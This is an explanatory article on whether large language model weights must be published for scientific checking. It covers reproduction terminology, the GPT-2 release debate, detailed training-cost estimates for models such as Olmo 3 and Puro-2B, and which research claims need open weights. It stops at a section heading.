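# Does science need the weights of large language models to be released, given what they cost to train?

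## What it means to reproduce a language model result

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. By adding one token after another, it can write an essay, answer a question or produce working code. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. Many published results now depend on these models, because computer scientists study them and researchers in other fields use them as instruments. Scientists normally expect that people who had no part in a result can check it. This is hard with large language models because few groups can afford to build one. Many researchers conclude that developers should publish the trained models. Others object that this would also give the models to competitors and to people who will misuse them.

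### What a developer can publish

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine the probabilities the program assigns to tokens. The developer sets the weights to random values before training. The program then works through an enormous collection of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each round of adjustments is called a step, and a training run consists of many thousands of steps. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) can run the model on sufficient hardware, without the training text.

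A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, mostly so that developers can restart from it if something goes wrong. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, described how their team at Meta trained a model with 175 billion weights on 992 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, each from the last checkpoint. When the prediction error shot up, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, reduced the size of its adjustments to the weights and carried on. So the final weights of a big model depend on a fair number of improvised decisions, which a list of settings may not capture.

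How much of this outsiders can see depends on the developer. According to *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, an AI model has three main components: the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing the data and training on it.

The developer of a closed model keeps all three private, and outsiders use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) that sends text to the company's servers and returns a reply. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model.

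Outsiders can download an open-weight model's weights, tokenizer and running code, but usually not its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Such a model is much easier to download than to run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights in files of about 5.6 terabytes, and that even a heavily compressed version would be about 1.4 terabytes, too much for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards.

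Fully open models are released with their weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released five small ones on 30 November 2026, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists 1,707 released checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 steps. Researchers can use these to find the point in training at which an ability appears, or to resume a run from the middle and change something. IFM, an Abu Dhabi institute, released a much larger fully open model, with 375 billion weights, in September 2026, as reported in CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

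Prominent open releases rarely come with enough information about their data to meet even the Open Source Initiative's definition, which accepts a detailed account of how the developer built the data in place of the data itself. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases for a September 2026 report, and none gave the complete account that the definition requires, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

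### Three levels of checking

For years, computer scientists and other scientists used "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, and its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines both words. A result is reproduced when an independent group obtains it using the original authors' artifacts, and replicated when an independent group obtains it using artifacts it developed entirely by itself. ACM swapped the two definitions in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so the words have the opposite meanings on badges awarded before mid-May of that year.

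ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artifact as any digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated. Weights fit that description. A group is therefore attempting a reproduction if it runs the original test code on the original weights, or if it trains the model again from the original data and code. A group that gathers its own text and writes its own training code is attempting a replication.

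So "reproduction" covers checks of very different depth and cost, and a paper from November 2026 is unusually explicit about them. Language models' internal activity modestly predicts people's brain activity as they read or hear the same words, and models trained on computer code also get positive scores on such tests. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) tested whether learning from code contributes to those scores. Parra used 25 copies of a small model with about 124 million weights, five for each of five kinds of training text: simple English stories, Python, C, and the same C programs as assembly and as machine code. Each of the five copies had a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random parts of a run. On two of four sets of brain recordings, the models trained on English predicted the recordings better than the code models did,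 by 0.053 and 0.059 on a correlation scale. On the other two there was no reliable difference. The code models mostly scored close to untrained models with random weights.

The check that needs the least computing is to recalculate the statistics from saved outputs. Parra published a bundle of results that lets anyone recalculate every reported figure in minutes on an ordinary processor, without the model or the brain data. Doing so would expose an arithmetic error or a badly chosen significance test, but it cannot show whether the saved numbers were right.

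Reproducing the measurements requires rerunning the experiment from the weights, which in this case takes a GPU, the scoring scripts and the public brain recordings. The paper contains an error that a rerun could fix. One set of recordings comes from people listening to stories, and 417 of its 1,317 time points involve more preceding text than the model can take in at once. One script kept the most recent tokens, but another kept the earliest, so 411 time points received the same input as an earlier point, and Parra declined to interpret that measurement. A reader with only the saved numbers would see scores near zero and would need the weights to measure again with a corrected script.

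Retraining is the most thorough check, because it tests whether a finding holds up in a fresh run or arose by chance in one set of weights. Parra estimates from comparable runs that each model would need 10 to 11 hours of training, plus 1.5 to 6 hours to convert text to tokens, on a single data-centre GPU. All 25 models would take roughly 12 to 18 days on one such GPU. The new weights would not match the old ones bit for bit, since results differ slightly between devices, so a checker looks for the same pattern of scores.

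Even this careful release has gaps. Only five of the 25 models are public, all from one seed, while the main comparison treats the separately trained seeds as its units of evidence. An outsider who wants to rerun that comparison in full has to retrain the other twenty. The records also omit which compiler turned the C programs into machine code and which collections the C and Python came from, so anyone can retrain on the published text files, but nobody could rebuild those files in quite the same way. None of this is fatal at this scale, because retraining the missing models would take about two weeks on one card, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than twenty thousand times as many weights.

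### The argument for publishing weights

The case that many researchers make runs in four steps:

1. Other researchers must be able to check a scientific result.
2. When language models were small, other researchers could check results about them by retraining the models.
3. Large models cost too much for most groups to retrain.
4. Developers must therefore share the weights, so that others can check results about large models.

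The demand for checking is a norm, and ACM's badges are one way a profession has written it down. But what kind of check a given claim needs is a factual question. Recomputing may be enough for one claim, while another needs the weights, or the training data as well. Evidence on this comes from analysing each kind of claim and from surveys of published studies that relied on closed models, some of which their providers have since withdrawn.

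We can judge whether retraining served as a check on small models by looking at cases such as Parra's and that of Ai2's smallest Olmicro model, whose main training phase takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs. It also matters how closely retrained models resemble the originals, which can be measured.

The claim about expense depends on what training costs now. Accounts of that cost have to separate the final training run, which produces the released weights, from the experiments before it, because someone checking a result might need to pay for the final run but not the experiments.

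Unlike the other three claims, the conclusion is an inference. It holds only if having the weights lets outsiders make the checks that matter and no other arrangement would do as well. Experiments on released models bear on the first condition, and schemes that let researchers study a model in depth while its developer keeps the weights bear on the second. Even a sound inference would give only a reason for release, to be weighed against the results of misuse tests and the evidence on what companies and countries lose through release. The conclusion also substitutes one check for another. Retraining became too expensive, and published weights make a rerun possible but do not make retraining cheaper.

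### How the argument arose

The parts of this argument appeared separately over about three years. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. It published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, saying that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, but wanted to allow more time for discussion.

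OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 at intervals and studied the effects of each, an approach it called staged release. It released a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected research partners worked with the unreleased full model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model in November.

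The decision started a public dispute. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. Zhang's main point was that fake text, like doctored photographs, loses most of its power once the public knows how easily anyone can make it. Zhang thought OpenAI's reputation was good enough that nobody would doubt this result, but warned that other developers might lie, and that researchers who could not examine their work would have no way to tell.

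Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Zelikman worried less about spam than about astroturfing, or faking popular support, which a model like GPT-2 would make cheap and hard to detect. Zelikman suggested giving the model to some non-profit institutions for legitimate research, under contracts that limit its use to specific purposes.

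Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, brought cost into the discussion. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) roughly estimated what it would take to train the model. GPT-2's predecessor had taken 8 GPUs one month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so 80 GPUs for a month should be enough. At Amazon's rental prices that came to around $50,000, or perhaps double with trial and error. Howard argued that a hostile government could easily afford this and a small organisation could not, so withholding the model would mostly keep it from the people who might build defences. Even so, Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

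Later that year a team at Brown University, led by two master's students with no previous experience of language modelling, tested the estimate. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost of training at about $50,000, the estimated value of the cloud computing, which Google provided. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, and the GPT-2 researchers did not answer the team's messages, so the team rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens and later learned that the original dataset included documents as short as 40. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the test sets. In ACM's terms this comes close to a replication, though the team used another group's training code and the tokenizer that OpenAI had released. They published their weights, reasoning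 that if they could train such a model, many others could too.

The same was not true of its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 and which had 175 billion weights. That July, a group of volunteers calling themselves EleutherAI formed online to make a public replication of it. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, list the models the group released, the largest of which had 20 billion weights. In 2021 EleutherAI explained why it intended to publish such models. It argued that some safety research requires a large trained model, especially interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and that some abilities appear only at large sizes. It also wanted researchers with little money to be able to do this work. EleutherAI thought OpenAI had already created nearly all the risk of misuse by publishing its GPT-3 paper, which showed that a well-funded group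 could build such a model by scaling up a known design. But EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

All this concerned safety and fair access more than checking published results. The 2022 OPT paper explicitly links the cost of large models to access to their weights. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that the computing cost of these models makes them hard to replicate "without significant capital", and that the few available through APIs are hard to study because nobody outside gets the weights. They add that repeated attempts to replicate a model of this size would multiply the energy used. When they tried to repeat GPT-3's published scores on a reading-comprehension test through OpenAI's API, they could not, and could only guess that the two teams had set up the test differently. On a hate-speech test, where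 their own model did much better than GPT-3, they wondered whether the API had added safety controls missing from the model OpenAI had originally described. Even so, they openly released only the models with up to 66 billion weights, and offered the 175-billion one on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories.

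## What it costs to retrain a language model

The third step in the argument for publishing weights is that most groups cannot afford to retrain large models. Developers and analysts have published enough accounts of training costs to test this, but they define cost differently. Some count a single run with the settings already fixed, while others add the salaries and failed experiments that came before it.

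### How to price a training run

Analysts measure training compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. The simplest cost estimate multiplies the GPU-hours of the final training run by the hourly rent for a GPU.

Many developers keep their GPU-hours to themselves. Outsiders then start from the amount of arithmetic, which for an ordinary language model comes to roughly six operations per weight per training token. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula to turn operations into dollars:

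cost = operations ÷ (a GPU's peak operations per hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a GPU reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume a GPU that peaks at about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. On these assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs between about $12 million, with the best utilisation and the lowest price, and about $56 million, with the worst utilisation and the highest price. An outside estimate can therefore be several times too high or too low even when the count of operations is exactly right.

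For developers that own their chips, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) takes the price of the chips, servers and network equipment, charges the training run for the share of their useful life that it used up, and adds the cost of electricity. Pricing the same models at cloud rents gave results about twice as high on average, presumably because rent also has to cover the cloud company's other costs and its profit.

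Neither method covers staff or the experiments before the final run. Cottier and colleagues included both for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the development cost. Hardware made up 47–67% and electricity only 2–6%.

### The largest runs

Epoch AI, the non-profit institute for which Denain and Wu wrote their study, collects data on AI development. It lists Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In September 2025 Epoch estimated that the training took 246 million GPU-hours on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, which would cost $490 million at rents of about $2 an hour. Its estimate by the other method, hardware depreciation plus energy, was also $490 million. The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity,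 which would cost about $37 million at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, less than a tenth of the total.

A rule of thumb from a different source gives almost the same answer. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) assumes a GPU that costs $10,000 a year and sustains 300 trillion operations a second, or about 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation. Multiplying by Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations gives $500 million. This agreement supports the prices but is little evidence for the operation count, which Epoch had to infer from vague public statements by xAI and from assumptions about how far the company scaled up from Grok 3.

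The cost of training frontier models (the most advanced at any time) is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The computing used to train them has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Cost grows more slowly than computing because chips improve. Epoch estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4, close to the growth in cost.

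Cottier and colleagues estimated in June 2024 that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Their older growth figure is still cited, but it includes the years before the big spending began.

It is hard to tell whether the record cost of a training run is still rising at its recent pace. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts that record in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. It is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023, which means it has roughly doubled each year. But Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, and companies disclose less and less about the biggest ones. The newest model is also not always the most expensive to train. Epoch thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

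Forecasters disagree accordingly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for 2026 frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and expects one to three billion per model by late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, puts a frontier run at $1.5 billion in 2026. The disagreement hardly matters for checking results, since no university will spend even $490 million to check someone else's result.

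### Olmo 3 32B, a run with a full account

Retraining can only serve as a check if the developer has published the data and the recipe, so the cost of retraining a fully open model is more to the point. Ai2's Olmo 3 32B has 32 billion weights, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe where the time went. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

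1,024 GPUs × 56 days × 24 hours = 1,376,256 GPU-hours

1,376,256 GPU-hours × $2 = about $2.75 million

Most of the training time went to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on half the cluster and then 35 days on all of it. Each GPU could process 1,960 tokens a second, so an uninterrupted run at that speed would need about 780,000 GPU-hours. The days that Ettinger and colleagues report add up to about 977,000. Their figure includes time lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems, and anyone who repeated the run would lose time to such problems too.

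The last nine days went on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and reasons step by step. The final run is hard to separate from the experiments here, because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. It had no theory for predicting which settings would work best. In the first stage, it ran four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, to find how much each training step should change the weights. Someone repeating the work would need only the best run, though the saving is small beside the cost of pretraining.

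The $2.75 million also includes the cost of the whole cluster while half of it was idle or doing other work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours that the final runs used. For the 32-billion-weight model that reasons step by step, its figures add up to about 1.22 million GPU-hours, or $2.4 million at the same $2 per GPU-hour, and about 1.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Every retraining would use that much electricity again. The developers of OPT had this waste in mind when they argued for sharing large models.

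Ettinger and colleagues mention one comparable figure, for a much larger model. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its open-weight model DeepSeek V3 at $5.576 million in GPU rent. Neither DeepSeek's figure nor Ettinger and colleagues' own includes the cost of the research that led to the training recipe.

### The experiments before the final run

Morrison and colleagues also counted the computing used for research across the whole Olmo 3 series, which has models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 used 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which the final training runs took 1.49 million. The other 82.2% went to development: searches for good settings, failed runs, trials of different data mixtures, and ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient to see what it contributed. At $2 an hour, the final runs would cost about $3 million and the whole project nearly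 $17 million.

Even that excludes about 4.9 million GPU-hours that Ai2 used on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate synthetic training data with language models. Morrison and colleagues count these hours separately because Frontier's AMD chips are not directly comparable with H100s.

Development took 68.5% of the computing for pretraining, where the final run is large enough to outweigh many small trials, and more than 90% for every later stage. For one of those stages, a short phase of training on selected data between pretraining and post-training, the share was 97.5%. Each added stage brings its own trial and error. In an earlier accounting of a simpler training process (Morrison and others, 2025), development took only about half the computing.

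Denain and Wu found much the same at three companies. They took OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development from Epoch's earlier work. The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models each company had released, allowing about three months between the spending and the release.

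| Developer | Period or project | Computing for research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 series | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

The company figures are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. If Denain and Wu leave out the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes the research spending on those models. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments keep GPUs less busy than a final run does, so they account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

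Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's figure fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction is right.

A published recipe lets someone checking a result retrain a model without repeating the development experiments. A group retraining Olmo 3 can skip the 6.85 million GPU-hours of development because Ai2 has published the recipe it settled on. A group that wants to retrain GPT-4.5 has neither the data nor the settings, so it would first have to run its own experiments, and it would still end up with a different model.

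### Reaching an old level gets cheap

The cost of reaching any given level of ability has fallen very fast, which makes retraining more feasible outside companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, assuming 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for about 168 hours, which implies a price of $8 per chip-hour. This estimate is close to the $50,000 that the students at Brown University reported for their replication in the same year. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests for about $73, using an open-source training program called nanochat. The run took about three hours on a single machine with eight H100s.

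The cost has fallen nearly 600-fold in seven years, and cheaper chips explain only a small part of that. Epoch's figure of 49% a year applies to the period since 2023, but even if chips had improved at that rate since 2019, rerunning OpenAI's original recipe would still cost about $3,000. Most of the remaining fall comes from better data, model designs and training methods. Anyone who checks the work by rerunning the original recipe therefore benefits only from the cheaper hardware.

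The cost of matching more expensive models is also falling. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, developers spent tens of millions of dollars on training some 2023 models that another group could match for less than $10 million in 2026. *Memory Scarcity* gives a similar figure for reaching the level of the previous frontier, but its method applies post-training and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) to open-weight models that others have already pretrained. That low cost depends on other developers having released their weights.

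The best-documented cheap model trained from scratch is Puro-2B, which has about 2 billion weights and comes from a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a computing cost of $6,900 for the best version. Training that version took 22,514 GPU-hours on the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, over 17.6 days, with about ten days on 24 cards and a week on 96. The team trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens and has released the weights, data and code.

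The $6,900 figure depends on an unusually low price, about $0.31 per GPU-hour. Few public rental services offer the RTX 5090 because of Nvidia's licence terms, so Luo and colleagues based the price on the cost of their own machines and electricity, spread over five years. They calculate that an RTX 5090 gives about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200, a newer relative of the H100, rented at public prices. The same run on rented H200s might therefore cost around $19,000, if the H200s ran as efficiently. The $6,900 covers only the pretraining run, not data preparation, small trial models, failed runs, post-training, evaluation or the researchers' time.

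Luo and colleagues priced other small models in the same way. Reproducing SmolLM3-3B, a fully open model with 3 billion weights, would cost $719,000, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B would cost over $1.5 million. SmolLM3 has about 1.5 times as many weights as Puro-2B but would cost about a hundred times as much to reproduce. Part of the reason is that its developers trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, so it needed about twelve times as much arithmetic, assuming six operations per weight per token. Puro-2B's cheaper cards and faster, less precise arithmetic explain much of the rest.

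Puro-2B, the cheap model, is also weaker than SmolLM3. It averaged 43.5% on four tests of mathematics and coding, compared with 59.0% for SmolLM3, and 63.0% on eleven tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 68.4%. But Puro-2B beat the larger Llama model, which averaged 29.4% and 60.5% on the two sets, so training cost does not reliably predict the quality of small models.

### Equal scores, different models

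These falling prices do not refute the claim that retraining costs too much, because the $73 buys a different model with a score similar to GPT-2's. Karpathy's program trains a newer design on other text. Studying the resulting model would not show whether GPT-2 had memorised private information from its training data, or whether a mechanism that researchers reported finding inside GPT-2 is really there.

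Luo and colleagues also trained a cheaper Puro-2B, for $4,400, to match Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two models' averages over all 15 tests are almost the same, 55.5% for Puro-2B and 55.1% for Qwen2, but their scores on some individual tests differ much more. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, Puro-2B scored 20.7% and Qwen2 27.4%. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Puro-2B scored 41.1% and Qwen2 31.7%. Anyone who used Puro-2B to check a claim about how well Qwen2 writes code would underestimate its HumanEval score by nearly seven points.

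Outsiders cannot retrain many existing models at any price. The $1.5 million for Llama 3.2 3B is the price of the computing. Meta has not released the training text or the order in which it was used, so an outsider with $1.5 million could build another model of that size but could not reproduce Llama 3.2 3B. SmolLM3's developers published their data and settings, so the $719,000 is the price of reproducing that model.

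Cheap training helps other groups test claims about methods. If a paper claims that ordering the data a certain way gives better models, another group can test this on its own models, so the paper's original weights matter much less. Luo and colleagues could afford to train Puro-2B twice on the same data in different orders, which is the kind of experiment that fully open models allow.

### Running released weights

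Rerunning an experiment on published weights requires enough GPU memory to hold them. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so 32 billion weights take 64 gigabytes. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives about 700 gigabytes for GPT-3's 175 billion weights, a figure based on four bytes per weight. At two bytes, they would take about 350 gigabytes.

The table compares the cost of retraining a model once with the rent for hardware that can run the finished model. Luo and colleagues estimated the training costs for Puro-2B and SmolLM3. The training costs for Olmo 3 are the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted, priced at $2 each. The rents are those Luo and colleagues listed in August 2026.

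| Model | Weights | Retraining it once | GPU that can hold the weights | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | $6,900 | one RTX 5090 (32 GB) | $0.31 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | $719,000 | one RTX 5090 (32 GB) | $0.31 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | about $510,000 | one RTX 5090 (32 GB) | $0.31 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | about $2.4 million | one A100 (80 GB) | $1.79 |

An experiment that used Olmo 3 32B for a whole day would cost about $43 in GPU rental, while retraining the model would cost more than fifty thousand times as much. This difference is the strongest practical argument for publishing weights, and it holds for nearly every model that fits on one or two GPUs.

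The advantage shrinks for the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's files take up 5.6 terabytes, or two bytes for each of its reported 2.8 trillion weights. An H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 40 of them, leaving almost no room for the text the model is processing. Servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so a laboratory would need six servers, or 48 GPUs. At $4 per GPU-hour, that is $192 an hour, and 36 hours would cost as much as training Puro-2B from scratch.

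Compression reduces the hardware needed. The 1.4-terabyte version, at half a byte per weight, would just fit on ten H200s. Two servers with sixteen H200s in total would leave enough memory to run it, for $64 an hour. But compression rounds the weights, so the compressed model can give somewhat different answers, and an exact check of a published score would need the full version. A laboratory without its own servers could still rent them for a day or two, so weights of this size are usable for research, though not for casual use.

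### Which models are too expensive to retrain

Retraining a model with fewer than about a billion weights is usually affordable. Parra's 25 small models took about two weeks to train on one GPU, and training a model to GPT-2's level now costs $73. If researchers who study such models publish their data and code, other groups can retrain the models, so publishing the weights is convenient but not essential.

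For models with about 2 to 7 billion weights, whether a group can retrain one depends more on the training recipe than on the model's size. Many university groups could afford the $6,900 to retrain Puro-2B, but few could afford half a million dollars for Olmo 3 7B or SmolLM3, and nobody outside Meta can retrain Llama 3.2 3B at any price. Most small models that researchers use are closer to these three models than to Puro-2B, because developers who want the best scores train small models on far more text than a cheap recipe would use.

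Retraining a model with 32 billion weights once costs more than $2 million and uses a thousand GPUs for most of two months. A national computing centre could do this once for an important result, but many results would need more than one run. Parra trained five copies of each small model, and doing the same with Olmo 3 32B would cost about $12 million. The claim therefore holds for almost everyone for models of this size and above, and for everyone except a few companies and governments at the frontier.

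## Which scientific claims need the weights

Few groups can retrain a large model, so outsiders can usually repeat an experiment on one only if its weights are published. But outsiders can check some claims about language models without the weights, and for others they need more than the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) sorts research on language models into six goals and works out what each requires. It covers research whose conclusions should still hold after the day of the experiment, and starts from three problems that such research faces when it uses closed models.

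### Three problems with closed models

A provider can change a closed model without renaming it, or withdraw it. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly and, at least in the past, has not always announced the changes. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether a number was prime. Results shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, so a March score could have badly misled anyone who used a model with the same name in June.

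Both of those GPT-3.5 versions have been retired, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on them. Keeping records helps a little. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 models to the same 96 prompts, and it comes with every answer from eight runs of each prompt, more than 80,000 in all. Anyone can use those files to recalculate the results after a model is retired, but not to ask the model a new question.

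A provider could solve the problem by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time and giving them assurances they can trust. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that does this. With open weights, anyone can keep a copy that never changes. Software and hardware can still affect the results, so researchers should report those too.

A closed model is usually a language model with other software around it, and outsiders cannot tell which part produced a result (the credit assignment problem). The provider may add hidden instructions (a system prompt) or web search results to the user's text before it reaches the model. A sampling rule that the provider may not disclose then picks each token from the model's probabilities, and a filter may block or change the finished reply.

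In a 2023 experiment that Michaelov and colleagues cite, a language model connected to a calculator did better at arithmetic than the language model alone. If a closed product does arithmetic well, outsiders cannot tell whether the model learned arithmetic or the company attached a calculator. Comparisons between products have a similar problem. Even small changes to a prompt can change a model's output, so two products may score differently only because their hidden prompts differ. Researchers can run the model by itself if they have the weights, or if the provider offers the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Otherwise they can test the product as a whole, but cannot say why it does well or badly.

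A closed model generally returns only text, without the probabilities behind it. This is a problem for a doctor who wants to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis, because most methods of estimating confidence use those probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match the probabilities it computed.

The same goes for tests of grammar. The most reliable test checks whether the model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a slightly altered, incorrect one. Someone with only text output has to ask the model which sentence is correct. That tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar, and it favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which many closed models are. In another of Michaelov and colleagues' examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something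 instead. Researchers want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but its most probable word may be neither. Since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early closed model, were retired, Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that gives researchers the probabilities of tokens they choose. They also know of none that exposes its internal activity.

### What each research goal requires

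The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts for the six goals, with a made-up claim to illustrate each.

| Research goal | Example of a claim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Some system has passed this exam at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable solutions | This proof of the theorem is correct | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Model A answers 70% of these questions correctly | Only if the provider solves versioning | Yes |
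| Comparison | Model A translates better than model B | Only if the provider solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Behavioural interpretability | Model A makes these errors because of its training text | Only if the provider solves all three problems | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | These internal parts of model A copy repeated phrases | No | Sometimes; the training data or code may be necessary too |

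An existence proof needs only one recorded success, so any system will do, including one that its provider has since withdrawn. But one success can't be used to predict what the system will do next time. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call many of the most alluring findings on closed models "essentially anecdotes", and recall that early research on animal minds relied on anecdotes and ran into many dead ends. An anecdote can still serve as an existence proof, but later papers are wrong to cite it as evidence of a stable ability, and with a closed model readers also have to trust the record.

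A model's weights don't help anyone check a verifiable solution. If a model writes a mathematical proof, mathematicians can go through it line by line, or run a formal version through a proof-checking program. The result does not depend on which model wrote the proof or whether that model still exists. But checking the claim that a model can prove theorems of a certain difficulty is an evaluation, because someone has to count the model's failures as well as its successes.

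Michaelov and colleagues also make an exception for research on how chatbots affect people. A study of whether conversations with a chatbot change people's opinions should generally test one that people use, and most of those are closed. The findings may not carry over to the next version, but a single demonstration that a popular product can cause harm is worth publishing.

The verdict on behavioural interpretability looks too generous to open weights. This kind of research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its outputs, for example by tracing an error to the training text. Michaelov and colleagues' checklist for authors requires enough information about the model's design, including its training data, to rule out other explanations, but most open-weight developers do not publish their training data. Michaelov and colleagues also acknowledge that even in plain evaluation, a score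 can mislead if the test questions were in the model's training data.

An analysis like this can show what an outsider is unable to rule out, but not how often a study's conclusions change because a provider updated a model or rewrote a hidden prompt. That frequency matters for how strict the rules should be. Michaelov and colleagues say that reviewers have valid grounds to reject a paper that draws inferences from closed models without justifying them. That rule would keep a lot of sound work out of print if most conclusions still hold after a change of version, but journals and conferences should have adopted it years ago if few do. Finding out how many hold requires repeating studies.

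### Claims about a model and claims about a method

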